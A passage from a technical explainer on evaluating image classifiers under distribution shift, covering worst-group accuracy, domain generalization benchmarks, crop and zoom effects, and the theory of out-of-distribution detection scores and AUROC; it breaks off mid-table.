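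Macro F1 still depends on the mix of classes. In the ocelot example, it falls from 75.0% to 68.3%. The new cameras have so many ocelots that the 280 missed ones make many of the "empty" answers wrong, and the F1 for "empty" drops from 0.90 to 0.64. Macro F1 can also change because a rare species appears in only one of the test sets. Balanced accuracy, the plain average of the per-class accuracies, stays at 75% in the example. Camelyon17 avoids the problem by including equal numbers of tumour and normal patches in every part of the dataset, so its drop can't come from a changed mix.

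Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group $g$ the classifier handles worst:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{worst}} = \min_g\, \text{acc}_g$$

If the groups in the ocelot example are the two classes, worst-group accuracy is 60% at both sets of cameras. The groups can also be domains. WILDS includes the task of identifying land use in satellite images, and Koh and colleagues report that one network was 55.3% accurate on images from the Americas and 32.8% accurate on images from Africa. An average dominated by American images would hide the low accuracy for Africa.

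Worst-group accuracy is reliable only if each group has enough images. The number of photographs per camera in iWildCam ranges from 1 to 8,494, and a camera with one photograph can only score 0% or 100%. For a dataset of product reviews by thousands of users, Koh and colleagues therefore report accuracy for the user at the 10th percentile rather than for the worst user.

### Ordinary training and how to choose a model

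Training data often comes from several domains, and some training methods use labels that record each image's domain. CORAL pushes the features from different domains towards the same mean and covariance. IRM aims to learn features on which the same final classifier works best in every domain. Group DRO minimises the error on whichever domain has the highest error. Ordinary training ignores the domain labels and minimises the average error over all images.

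Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared ordinary training with eight such methods on seven datasets, including PACS, which contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. They held out each domain in turn and trained on the others. They tried 20 random settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. Their software for these tests is called DomainBed.

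With careful tuning, ordinary training did about as well as any of the special methods. It also beat the best earlier published results on four datasets, scoring 85.7% on PACS, for example, compared with 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that the improvement came from a larger network, stronger data augmentation and better tuning, and that other methods might improve with the same changes.

They also found that results depend on how researchers choose among the trained models. They compared three ways:

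- **Training-domain validation:** choose the model with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training domains.
- **Leave-one-domain-out:** train several models with the same settings, each without one of the training domains, and test each on the domain it missed. Choose the settings with the best average and retrain on all the training domains.
- **Test-domain validation:** choose the model with the highest accuracy on images from the test domain.

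The table shows average accuracy over the seven datasets, then results for Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the relation between colour and label varies by domain.

| Way of choosing | Ordinary training, average | Best special method, average | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
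| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test-domain validation | 68.9% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM leads ordinary training by nearly 12 points on Colored MNIST when researchers choose the model using validation data from the test domain, but the lead vanishes when that data comes from the training domains. A hospital that installs a classifier usually has no labelled images of its own for making this choice. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore reject test-domain validation as a benchmark, and they consider a training method incomplete unless it specifies how to choose a model. In 2026, Ponnock followed a strict version of this rule, making every choice with ordinary validation images and testing each saved model only once on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and the other shifted sets.

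Koh and colleagues confirmed the main finding on other data. On Camelyon17's fifth hospital, ordinary training reached 70.3%, compared with 59.5% for CORAL, 64.2% for IRM and 68.4% for Group DRO. On unseen iWildCam cameras, CORAL had a slightly higher macro F1 than ordinary training (32.8% and 31.0%), but IRM had only 15.1%. The special methods clearly helped on just one dataset, a set of online comments with subpopulation shift, where Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%. In 2024, Yu and colleagues still knew of no method that greatly improved results across many kinds of shift.

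Later work is less settled on how to choose a model. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got better results from training-domain validation than from leave-one-domain-out, although about four fifths of the difference for ordinary training came from Colored MNIST. Koh and colleagues validated on a separate unseen domain. On Camelyon17, choosing a model by its accuracy on the training hospitals gave 98.7% on those hospitals and 65.8% on the fifth hospital, while choosing by accuracy on the fourth gave 93.2% and 70.3%. Results varied so much between runs that this advantage is only suggestive, and on five other datasets it was about a point or less.

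*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) also reports that models with high accuracy on training-domain validation images often do badly on the test domain. It attributes this to misleading patterns that the training and validation images share, and suggests that DomainBed's results may therefore understate how well existing methods perform. If so, when a method only matches ordinary training, poor model selection may be part of the reason.

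### Two shifted test sets, two kinds of mistake

Testing on one unseen domain may not reveal how a classifier will fail on the next. For *The Cells Out of Sample (COOS) dataset and benchmarks*, Lu, Schormann and colleagues (2019) photographed mouse cells in which a fluorescent protein lights up one of seven parts of the cell. The classifier must name the part. Besides 41,456 training images, there are four test sets:

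- **Test1:** other images from the same plates as the training images.
- **Test2:** the same plates, but different wells (the small compartments that hold the cells).
- **Test3:** new plates from experiments repeated on other days, mostly months later.
- **Test4:** new plates from another day, photographed with a different microscope.

Lu and colleagues regard these differences as natural variation within one domain. But Test3 and Test4 are domain shifts under the definition used here, because they hold out whole experiments or a whole microscope. The table gives balanced error (100% minus balanced accuracy) for DeepLoc, a neural network, and for a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses hand-designed texture measurements.

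| Classifier | Test1 | Test2 | Test3 | Test4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLoc | 1.2% | 1.5% | 7.4% | 5.4% |
| Texture measurements | 11.8% | 11.2% | 17.6% | 25.6% |

Test3 is harder for DeepLoc and Test4 is harder for the texture classifier, so neither set is simply "more shifted" than the other.

The mistakes also differed between Test3 and Test4. The classifiers often failed to recognise the early endosome, a small sorting compartment. They mostly confused it with the endoplasmic reticulum, a network of membranes, in Test3 and with the Golgi, which packages proteins, in Test4. One classifier, built on features learned without labels, recognised 98.4% of Golgi images in Test4 but only 74.9% in Test3, a weakness that testing on Test4 alone would have missed.

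An average over classes can also hide which classes the errors are in. On Test4, DeepLoc recognised more than 97% of the images in six classes but only 68.4% of the early endosomes, down from 98.9% on Test1. Such a drop is easy to find among seven classes, but Lu and colleagues point out that overall error might not reveal it among ImageNet's 1,000.

It is unclear why the confusions differ. Lu and colleagues noticed that early endosomes looked different in the two sets, and suggested that the cells' shapes or the microscope's lighting may have changed. Test4 also has only one plate per class, so a peculiarity of one plate could be mistaken for an effect of the microscope. Separating plate effects from microscope effects would require several plates per class from each microscope.

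## Zoomed and cropped images

Ordinary ImageNet code produces a crop shift even without a new camera or hospital, because it crops photographs differently for training and testing.

### One object at two sizes

For training, the code cuts a random rectangle out of each photograph and stretches it to 224 by 224 pixels. The rectangle typically covers 8% to 100% of the photograph's area. Researchers call this Inception crop, after the Inception network, whose designers introduced it. For testing, the code uses the fixed resize to 256 pixels and central 224-pixel crop described earlier.

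Suppose a photograph measures 500 by 375 pixels and shows an object 100 pixels wide. A square training crop with 30% of the area contains 56,250 pixels, so its side is about 237 pixels. Resizing the crop to 224 pixels on a side makes the object about 94 pixels wide. The test procedure scales the whole photograph by 256/375, which makes the object about 68 pixels wide. It then crops to the center, which doesn't change the object's size.

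| Square training crop, share of the area | Side before resizing | Object's width in training | Object's width in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 122 pixels | 183 pixels | 68 pixels |
| 30% | 237 pixels | 94 pixels | 68 pixels |
| 57.4% | 328 pixels | 68 pixels | 68 pixels |
| 75% (the largest square that fits) | 375 pixels | 60 pixels | 68 pixels |

Touvron and colleagues, in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, derive a general formula for square photographs. If a training crop covers a share $\sigma^2$ of the area, the object's two sizes are related by

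$$\frac{r_{\text{test}}}{r_{\text{train}}} = \sigma \times \frac{256}{224}$$

The ratio of an object's apparent size in testing to its apparent size in training averages about 0.80 over all training crops, so objects usually look smaller in testing. For a 30% crop of a square photograph, the ratio is 0.63. In the 500 by 375 example it is 0.72, because the test procedure scales the photograph by its shorter side.

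The mismatch matters because a convolutional network has no built-in ability to recognise an object at any size and must learn this from the object sizes in its training images. Avoiding very small training crops can reduce the mismatch. *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (2020) raises the minimum crop from 8% to 30% of the image area. The average training crop then grows from 54% to 65%, closer to the 77% that the test crop covers in a square photograph.

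### Correcting the test resolution

Touvron and colleagues instead make objects larger in testing. Enlarging the photograph and still cutting out 224 pixels would show less of the scene, so they enlarge the crop in the same proportion. They trained a ResNet-50 on 224-pixel crops and tested it at several sizes:

| Side of the test crop | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 29.4% |
| 128 pixels | 65.4% |
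| 224 pixels | 77.0% |
| 256 pixels | 78.0% |
| 288 pixels | 78.4% |
| 320 pixels | 78.3% |
| 384 pixels | 77.7% |
| 448 pixels | 76.6% |

The network performs best at 288 pixels, although it was not trained at that size. At 288 pixels, the object in the earlier example would be about 88 pixels wide, close to its width of 94 pixels in the 30% training crop.

Larger crops also have a drawback. Near its end, the network averages each feature over a grid of positions, and this grid grows from 7 by 7 for a 224-pixel crop to 14 by 14 for a 448-pixel crop. The averages then have a different spread from those the final layers were trained on. The effect is clearest for small crops. At 64 pixels the grid is only 2 by 2, and 29.8% of the averaged features are exactly zero, compared with 0.5% at 224 pixels.

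Touvron and colleagues therefore retrained the last few layers at the new test size, which raised the ResNet-50's accuracy to 79.0% at 384 pixels. A network trained on 128-pixel crops and then retrained in this way reached 77.1% at 224 pixels, slightly better than the network trained at 224 without this retraining.

They also report top-5 accuracy before and after the correction:

| Network | Test crop, pixels | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
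|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 224 → 384 | 76.1% → 79.1% | 92.9% → 94.6% |
| PNASNet-5-Large | 331 → 480 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 96.2% → 96.8% |
| ResNeXt-101 32x48d | 224 → 320 | 85.4% → 86.4% | 97.6% → 98.0% |

The ResNet-50 comparison overstates the effect, because a better training recipe had already added about 0.8 points of top-1 accuracy. The other two networks started from published weights. For the ResNeXt-101, the correction raised top-5 accuracy by fewer points than top-1 accuracy, but it removed a larger share of the top-5 errors, about one in six compared with one in fifteen top-1 errors.

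### Two versions of Inception crop

Networks trained with "Inception crop" have not all seen the same range of object sizes. Chou (2026), in *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop*, found that two widely used programming libraries implement it differently. PyTorch picks the crop's area at random, with every permitted area equally likely. TensorFlow picks the height that way, which makes small areas more common. The probability density of an area $A$ is then roughly

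$$f(A) \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{A}}$$

For example, suppose we take square crops from a square photograph, with a minimum area of 5% of the photograph. A crop with half the photograph's height has only a quarter of its area, so sampling heights evenly produces more small crops than sampling areas evenly. PyTorch samples areas evenly and would choose an area below 25% about 21% of the time, compared with about 36% for TensorFlow, which samples heights evenly.

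Chou discovered the difference when he tried to reproduce a published result and his training errors didn't match. He then trained 522 small vision transformers with different minimum areas and training lengths. The table shows some of the top-1 accuracies, each averaged over three networks. An epoch is one pass through the training images.

| Training length | PyTorch, minimum 5% | TensorFlow, minimum 5% | PyTorch, minimum 25% | TensorFlow, minimum 25% |
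|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 epochs | 67.35% | 65.55% | 69.67% | 69.15% |
| 90 epochs | 76.92% | 76.25% | 77.16% | 77.16% |
| 300 epochs | 79.73% | 79.75% | 78.86% | 79.01% |

The TensorFlow version scores 1.8 points lower after 30 epochs with a 5% minimum, but no lower after 300 epochs. Longer training favours smaller crops. Chou suggests that small crops may delay when a network starts memorising its training images, though he has no firm explanation.

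He also found that the smallest crops largely determine the effect of the whole range of crop sizes. He tried a "Beta crop", which makes very small crops gradually rarer instead of excluding all those below a fixed minimum area. When he matched it to the PyTorch version, so that 5% of the crops in each fell below the same area, accuracy was about the same or slightly higher in most tests. The experiments cover only one network design and one dataset. They also use ordinary validation images, so they don't show whether either version makes a network better at recognising zoomed objects.

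### The best of 324 zooms

A test on zoomed images can ask how accurate a network would be if someone always chose the right zoom. Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, ran such a test on six classifiers. For each image, they did the following:

1. They resized the image so that its shorter side had one of 36 lengths, from 10 to 1,024 pixels.
2. They divided the resized image into a grid of three by three cells.
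3. They cut a 224-pixel square around the centre of each cell, filling in black where the square extended beyond the image.
4. They classified all 36 × 9 = 324 versions and counted the image as correct if at least one answer was right.

They also repeated the count with the 36 zooms that mattered most.

| Network | One standard crop | Best of 36 zooms | Best of 324 zooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.16% | 85.19% | 90.03% |
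| ResNet-50 | 75.75% | 94.46% | 96.78% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.03% | 94.19% | 96.78% |
| Random guesses, all different | 0.1% | 3.6% | 32.4% |

These figures are upper bounds, because the tester needs the true label to know which zoom worked. In actual use, a classifier would produce 324 answers with no indication of which is right. Repeated guessing doesn't explain most of the gain, since 36 random guesses would reach only 3.6%. But a zoom can also produce the right label for a bad reason, such as a background that often appears with the object.

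The gain looks less dramatic when compared with top-5 accuracy. With a single standard crop, PyTorch's ResNet-50 already ranks the true class among its top five for 92.9% of images. For many images, the right zoom may therefore only move the true class from second or third place to first.

Taesiri and colleagues suggest that much of the progress since AlexNet may have come from networks learning where to look, and less from describing what they see better. AlexNet's 90.03% is consistent with this, but AlexNet was scored on the best of 324 attempts and the newer network on a single attempt. The ResNet-50 also gains 21 points with 324 attempts.

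Methods that don't use the label recover much less. Taesiri and colleagues adapted MEMO, which adjusts a network's weights for each test image so that its average prediction over 16 altered copies becomes more confident. With random zooms as the copies, a ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.13% to 77.50% on ImageNet and from 0.00% to 1.31% on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that ResNet-50 networks got wrong. Choosing the best of 324 zooms for each image gave 66.68% on ImageNet-A, but that figure is hard to interpret because ImageNet-A has only 200 classes, so 324 guesses are enough to cover every class.

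### A bias towards the centre

Taesiri and colleagues also measured how often the best zoom succeeded at each of the nine positions. The centre was best on every dataset they tested. Its lead over the worst position was about 1 to 5 points on ImageNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, but about 25 points on ImageNet-A and about 23 points on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects taken from varied viewpoints and against varied backgrounds.

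Enlarging each ImageNet-A image and cropping to the middle raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from well under 1% to 14.58%. A vision transformer reached 24.69% with the same method, close to the 24.1% scored by a network trained specifically for robustness. A higher score on ImageNet-A may therefore mean that a network is better at ignoring the edges of a picture, not at recognising unusual objects. For ObjectNet, Taesiri and colleagues attribute the bias towards the centre to the long, narrow format of the smartphone photographs.

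Zooming in on the centre did not help CLIP, even on these two datasets. CLIP seems to need some background around an object, so the best zoom for one network may work poorly for another.

To build a test that zooming alone can't solve, Taesiri and colleagues collected images from several benchmarks, keeping those that CLIP ViT-L/14 got wrong at all 324 zooms. They regenerated the corrupted images from uncropped originals because the ImageNet-C versions sometimes no longer contain the object. Removing images with doubtful labels left 10,980. ResNet-50 classifies 14.74% of these correctly, and the best network, which takes 800-pixel images, classifies 39.00% correctly. CLIP scores 1.86%, mostly because the images were selected from those it got wrong. ResNet-50 scores low on ImageNet-A for the same reason. Taesiri and colleagues also estimate that 14.7% of the remaining labels are wrong.

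### Several objects, or part of one

Cropping affects top-1 and top-5 accuracy differently, depending on what remains in the image. Suppose a photograph labelled "laptop" shows a tabby cat lying on a laptop. The rankings below are invented, but the classes are all among ImageNet's 1,000.

| What the crop shows | Highest-ranked classes | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laptop and the cat | Tabby, laptop, notebook | Wrong | Correct |
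| The laptop alone | Laptop, notebook, desktop computer | Correct | Correct |
| A few keys | Computer keyboard, space bar, laptop | Wrong | Correct |

When a crop contains several known objects, top-5 accuracy counts a prediction as correct even if the network ranks the wrong object first, as long as the labelled class is among its top five. Zooming in on the labelled object can then raise top-1 accuracy while leaving top-5 accuracy unchanged. Zooming in on a different object would make both measures meaningless, because the label would no longer fit the image.

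A crop that shows only part of an object removes the details that separate its class from similar ones. The classifier may then rank the wrong class first, but the true class can still be in the top five if only a few classes share the visible part. A patch of brown fur fits many of ImageNet's dog breeds, so the true breed may not be in the top five either.

Testing with labels that allow several answers gives some idea of how much having a single label per image affects measured accuracy. Taesiri and colleagues found that ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy with the standard crop rose from 75.75% to 82.63% with revised labels that can name more than one object per image. The revised labels also correct some mistakes, so not all of the difference comes from images with several objects.

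Small training crops can cause similar confusion. If a crop of a laptop photograph contains only keys, the network still trains on it as an example of "laptop". Chou cites earlier findings that strong augmentation can make networks confuse classes that look alike or often appear together.

### Object size, position and background

The ImageNet zooms change the size of the object and the amount of background together. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) varied them separately in *Corner Cases*. They first measured the boxes that annotators had drawn around ImageNet objects, and found that most objects are near the centre and that objects fill about half of the image on average.

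They then cut out each object's box, filled the hole with generated background, and pasted the object back at a chosen size, either in the centre or in the top right corner. They used either the object's own background or that of another, randomly chosen image. The image was always 224 pixels wide. The table gives top-1 accuracy for ConvNeXt-Base, which classifies 85.86% of ordinary validation images correctly.

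| Object's size, pixels | Share of the image | Own background, centre | Own background, corner | Random background, centre | Random background, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 × 112 | 25% | 79.82% | 76.54% | 67.43% | 60.92% |
| 84 × 84 | 14% | 74.42% | 70.05% | 50.81% | 46.47% |
| 56 × 56 | 6% | 59.62% | 50.14% | 20.15% | 14.98% |

An object's size affects accuracy more than its position. On a random background, shrinking a central object from 112 to 56 pixels lowers accuracy by 47 points, while moving the 112-pixel object to the corner lowers it by less than 7. The background matters most when the object is small. At 56 pixels, the network correctly classifies about three times as many central objects on their own backgrounds as on random ones, so much of its success on the objects' own backgrounds must depend on the surroundings.

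Higher accuracy on ordinary images doesn't guarantee higher accuracy on zoomed or cropped ones. Fatima and colleagues compared a basic ResNet-50 with one trained on heavily altered images. The second was more accurate on the validation set (80.33% against 76.13%) but less accurate on 112-pixel objects placed in the corner of a random background (36.40% against 46.57%).

The pasted images are artificial. Each object appears in a visible rectangle, stretched to a square, and a random background may still contain other known objects. Top-5 accuracy would help show whether the network missed the pasted object or merely ranked something in the background above it, but Fatima and colleagues report only top-1. They did show that a network can learn to classify small objects. After they retrained a ResNet-50 on equal numbers of images of every kind, it correctly classified about 54% of the 56-pixel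 objects on random backgrounds, both in the centre and in the corner. Some of that improvement may come from learning to find pasted rectangles.

### Shifts of a few pixels

Even a crop that keeps the object at the same size can change a classifier's prediction. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reports that shifting an image by a single pixel changed the predictions of the networks of the time in about 30% of cases. The test placed a resized image inside a larger one, which was not done in training, so the figure may overstate the problem for ordinary photographs.

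In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested a more natural shift. They resized each image to 256 by 256 pixels and moved the 224-pixel crop slightly, as if the camera had turned a little. One column of pixels leaves the crop on one side and another enters on the opposite side. They used only images in which the object stayed fully visible. The table gives the share of images whose predicted label stayed the same, first for a random shift and then for the shift most likely to change it.

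| Network | Random shift, 1 pixel | Worst shift, 1 pixel | Random shift, 9 pixels | Worst shift, 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.50% | 86.45% | 91.60% | 69.78% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 97.92% | 94.35% | 96.33% | 85.65% |
| open-CLIP | 94.44% | 85.37% | 90.54% | 65.25% |
| DINOv2 | 97.60% | 93.45% | 95.87% | 84.16% |

Training on a huge collection of images doesn't solve the problem. Open-CLIP was trained on about two billion and is no more stable than the ResNet-50.

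These shares don't measure accuracy, because a label can change from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong, and a classifier that gave every image the same label would score 100%. Top-1 accuracy over the whole test set may hardly change if the gains and losses cancel out. Top-5 accuracy should be steadier for each image, since a small change in the logits often swaps the top two classes but pushes the true class out of the top five only if it was near fifth place.

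Shifman and Weiss also tested the features. For each image, they found the most similar of 1,300 images of the same class and checked whether a shift changed the match. With DINOv2, at least one shift of a single pixel changed the match for nearly 38% of images. This is a strict test, because two candidates may be almost equally similar. A detection score that uses the distance to the nearest training image could stay nearly the same even when the nearest image changes.

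Their remedy is a program that computes a number for every possible crop from its pixels and passes the crop with the highest number to the network. A picture shifted by one pixel still contains most of the same crops, so the program usually picks the same one. The formula for the number can be almost arbitrary, since the choice only has to be consistent. With a random formula, the share of images that kept their label under the worst one-pixel shift rose from 93.45% to 98.68% for DINOv2, while accuracy fell from 84.11% to 82.66%.

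### The zoomed ostrich

Yang and colleagues zoomed in on the ostrich photograph mentioned earlier, which changed its detection scores but not its predicted label. A ResNet-50 labels the original correctly with about 100% confidence. They compared the photograph's detection scores with those of the new-class images in ImageNet-OOD, before and after zooming in. ViM, one of these scores, combines the logits with a measure of how far the features depart from the usual pattern in training.

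| Detection score | ImageNet-OOD images ranked below the original | ImageNet-OOD images ranked below the zoomed version |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | Over 99% | 95.3% |
| Energy | Over 99% | 83.7% |
| ViM | Over 99% | 61.6% |
| ReAct | Over 99% | 61.4% |

After the zoom, the network still classifies the image as an ostrich with 98% confidence, so it counts as correct for both top-1 and top-5 accuracy. But if an engineer sets each detector's threshold to flag 95% of the new-class images, MSP would just accept the zoomed ostrich, while the other three detectors would flag it. ReAct scores nearly 39% of the new-class images as more familiar than the zoomed ostrich.

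The difference may arise partly because the energy score falls if the zoom lowers all the logits by a similar amount, while MSP barely changes. ViM and ReAct also depend on the features themselves, which a zoom can change without changing which class has the highest logit.

This single image was chosen to illustrate a point, so it doesn't show how often zooming has this effect or whether MSP usually holds up better. Yang and colleagues' systematic tests use corruptions, renditions and sketches instead of zooms. ImageNet-C's corruptions include "zoom blur", but that smears the picture without enlarging the object.

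A systematic test would apply the same series of zooms to thousands of images and report accuracy and AUROC at each zoom level. It would also need to zoom the new-class images. Otherwise, a detector that responded only to the zoom would seem to get worse at recognising new classes.

### Agreement between transformed copies

An engineer can base a detection score on how similar the network's answers are across several versions of an image, rather than on a single version. Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018), in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, assume that harmless changes to an image should be less likely to change a correct answer than a wrong one. They make five copies of the image: one flipped left to right, one slightly blurred, one in greyscale, one with higher contrast and one with adjusted brightness.

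The simplest version of their method compares the probabilities $p$ for the original with the probabilities $q$ for one copy, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical, and grows as they differ more. Suppose a network with three classes gives two images the same probabilities, 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. For a greyscale copy of the first image, it gives 0.68, 0.22 and 0.10, a divergence of about 0.001. For a greyscale copy of the second, it gives 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10, a divergence of about 0.37. MSP can't separate the originals because it is 0.70 for both, but a threshold of 0.1 on the divergence would flag only the second.

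Bahat and Shakhnarovich get better results by combining all the copies. They take the classifier's highest logits for the original image and the logits of the same classes for each copy, and feed them all to a much smaller network. They train this detector to predict whether the classifier's answer is wrong, using images the classifier did not train on. They report better failure detection than earlier methods on ImageNet and two smaller datasets. The method works with any classifier that returns scores for its classes, but each image needs six runs of the classifier instead of one.

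One way to detect new classes is to train a classifier without some of the known classes and use the omitted classes as examples of the unknown. The resulting detector is then applied to a classifier trained on all the classes. Its success depends on how closely the real unknown objects resemble the omitted ones.

Their fixed set of copies does not include zooms or crops, though the same comparison would work with them. By this measure the ostrich would look stable, since a fall in confidence from about 100% to 98% gives a divergence of only about 0.02. Unlike a flipped or greyscale copy, a tight crop may show a different object or none, and the answers would then disagree even if the original answer was right. Agreement can also mislead, because a network that misclassifies an unknown animal as a fox may do so in every copy.

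## Why AUROC and top-k accuracy can disagree

Zooming in on the ostrich lowered its detection scores without changing its label. This can happen because top-k accuracy depends only on how a network ranks the classes within each image, while AUROC depends only on how a detection score ranks the images. Two simple changes to a network's output prove that neither measure determines the other.

### Same AUROC, ruined accuracy

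Suppose an engineer loads the list of class names in the wrong order, so that every output carries the name of some other class. The network still gives the dog photograph probabilities of 0.885, 0.046, 0.044 and so on, but the 0.885 now stands beside "teapot" instead of "Samoyed". If $\pi$ is the reordering, then for every image

$$\max_k p_{\pi(k)}(x) = \max_k p_k(x)$$

MSP is the highest probability, whichever class it belongs to, so reordering the classes doesn't change any image's MSP or the AUROC for separating known classes from new ones. The maximum logit and the energy score don't depend on the order of the classes either, and the Mahalanobis and KNN scores don't use the class outputs.

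Accuracy drops sharply because every answer that was right is now wrong. A wrong answer becomes right only if the output the network chose now carries the name of the image's true class. The top-1 accuracy of a ResNet-50 would fall from 76.13% to at most 23.87%, and probably close to zero. The AUROC for failure detection would also change, because failure detection depends on the labels.

### Same labels, almost any AUROC

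Now suppose a tester multiplies all the logits of an image $x$ by a positive constant $c(x)$, which can differ from image to image. The order of the classes stays the same, so top-k accuracy stays the same for every k. But MSP becomes

$$\text{MSP}_c(x) = \frac{1}{\sum_j e^{-c(x)\,(z_{\max} - z_j)}}$$

The differences $z_{\max} - z_j$ are never negative, so a larger constant shrinks the sum and raises MSP. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, MSP is 0.37 for a constant of 0.1, 0.67 for a constant of 1 and 0.95 for a constant of 3. If a single class has the highest logit, the tester can set MSP to any value between 1/C and 1, where C is the number of classes.

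With 1,000 classes, the tester could give every new-class image an MSP of 0.5, a share $q$ of the known-class images an MSP of 0.9, and the rest an MSP of 0.3. The AUROC would then equal $q$, which can be anything from 0% to 100%.

To choose the constants this way, the tester must already know which images show new classes. Some detectors instead estimate a useful constant from the image's features. *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (2023) introduces SCALE, which multiplies an image's activations by $e^r$, where

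$$r = \frac{\sum_j a_j}{\sum_{a_j > P_p} a_j}$$

Here $P_p$ is a chosen percentile of the image's own activations. When two of four activations are above $P_p$, activations of 4, 3, 2 and 1 give an $r$ of 10/7 and a factor of about 4.2. Activations of 9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give an $r$ of 10/9.5 and a factor of about 2.9. SCALE therefore boosts images with evenly spread activations more than images with a few dominant ones. *AdaSCALE* (2025) notes that ASH, which also removes some activations, slightly lowers accuracy, while SCALE preserves it.

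SCALE is guaranteed to preserve the order of the logits only if the last layer has no bias terms, because scaling the activations does not scale the biases. The method in *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) scales the logits themselves, so it cannot change any top-k result.

Scaling can also make detection worse. Guglielmo and Masana explain that SCALE's theory assumes the activations follow a bell curve cut off at zero. Under that assumption, scaling helps if the mean of the activations divided by their standard deviation is higher for known classes than for new ones, and hurts if it is lower. They found benchmarks where it was lower. On those benchmarks, removing activations separated known from new classes better than scaling did, at least for some percentiles.

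Rescaling can serve failure detection as well. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) subtracts the average logit $\mu$ from each of an image's logits and divides the results by their overall size:

$$z'_k = \frac{z_k - \mu}{\tau\,\lVert z - \mu \rVert_p}$$

The engineer tunes the constants $p$ and $\tau$. Both steps preserve the ranking of the classes, so the network makes the same mistakes, but the new confidence scores may better separate those mistakes from the right answers.

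### What the best possible score looks like

The best detection score for new classes is the likelihood ratio from Bayes' rule, also called a density ratio, turned upside down so that known classes score high:

$$s^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{known}}(x)}{p_{\text{new}}(x)}$$

Paplhám and colleagues explain that, by the Neyman-Pearson lemma (1933), no other score detects more new-class images while wrongly flagging the same share of known-class images. This score's ROC curve is therefore at least as high as any other at every point, so the area under it is the largest possible. *FLatS* (2023) includes a short proof of this last step.

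The best rule for top-k accuracy is to name the k classes with the highest P(y|x). This rule makes no use of the new-class images, and the density ratio makes no use of the labels. A small invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose there are only three kinds of picture:

| What the picture looks like | Share of known-class images | Share of new-class images | Density ratio | Probability of the likeliest known class |
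|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beagle | 50% | 10% | 5 | 0.99 |
| A husky or a malamute | 40% | 10% | 4 | 0.50 |
| A fox-like shape at night | 10% | 80% | 0.125 | 0.90 |

A classifier that outputs exactly these probabilities has a top-1 accuracy of 78.5%, the highest possible. But its MSP is higher for the night pictures than for the huskies and malamutes, and its AUROC is only 54.5%. Ranking the pictures by the density ratio gives an AUROC of 85.5%.

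If the engineer now merges "husky" and "malamute" into one class, the best possible accuracy rises to 98.5%, and the AUROC of MSP rises to 84.5%. The best possible AUROC stays at 85.5% because the pictures have not changed. Before the merge, MSP flagged the huskies and malamutes because their breed was uncertain, although they were plainly known animals.

Engineers usually can't compute the ratio because the density of new images is hard to obtain, as *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) points out. If they have examples of new images, they can train a classifier to separate them from known images, without class labels. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) shows that an ideal classifier of this kind ranks images exactly as the ratio does. If they have no examples, they can model the known images alone. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion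 Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves that this gives the best AUROC when new images are spread evenly over the space of possible inputs, but real photographs of new classes may not be spread that way.

MSP is better suited to failure detection. If a network's probabilities are accurate, one minus MSP is the chance that its top answer is wrong. Paplhám and colleagues note that the best way to withhold risky answers is to rank images by expected error.

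They also tested whether the choice of task matters in practice. They compared fourteen ways of estimating uncertainty on CIFAR-10 test images, each labelled by about fifty people. Having that many labels per image let them estimate how much of a network's error a perfect predictor would have avoided. They ranked the methods by how well each identified this avoidable error, and again by how well each detected new classes. The two rankings were nearly unrelated, with a correlation of 0.18 for near-OOD images and 0.04 for far-OOD ones.

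### Splitting AUROC into right and wrong answers

Accuracy does enter AUROC indirectly, because AUROC averages over all the known-class images, both those that the network labels correctly and those that it labels wrongly. Let $a$ be top-1 accuracy on the known-class images. Let $A_{\text{right}}$ be the AUROC when only the correctly classified ones count as images to accept, and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ the AUROC when only the misclassified ones do. Then

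$$\text{AUROC} = a \cdot A_{\text{right}} + (1-a) \cdot A_{\text{wrong}}$$

The formula is exact for any test set and any detection score. In the earlier example with five images, the images to accept had MSPs of 0.88, 0.70 and 0.45, and the images to flag had 0.60 and 0.30. If the network misclassified the image at 0.45, accuracy is ⅔, $A_{\text{right}}$ is 1 because all four pairs are in the right order, and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ is ½. The formula gives ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × ½ = 5/6, the same AUROC as before.

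The identity shows how a less accurate model can have the higher AUROC:

| | Accuracy | $A_{\text{right}}$ | $A_{\text{wrong}}$ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
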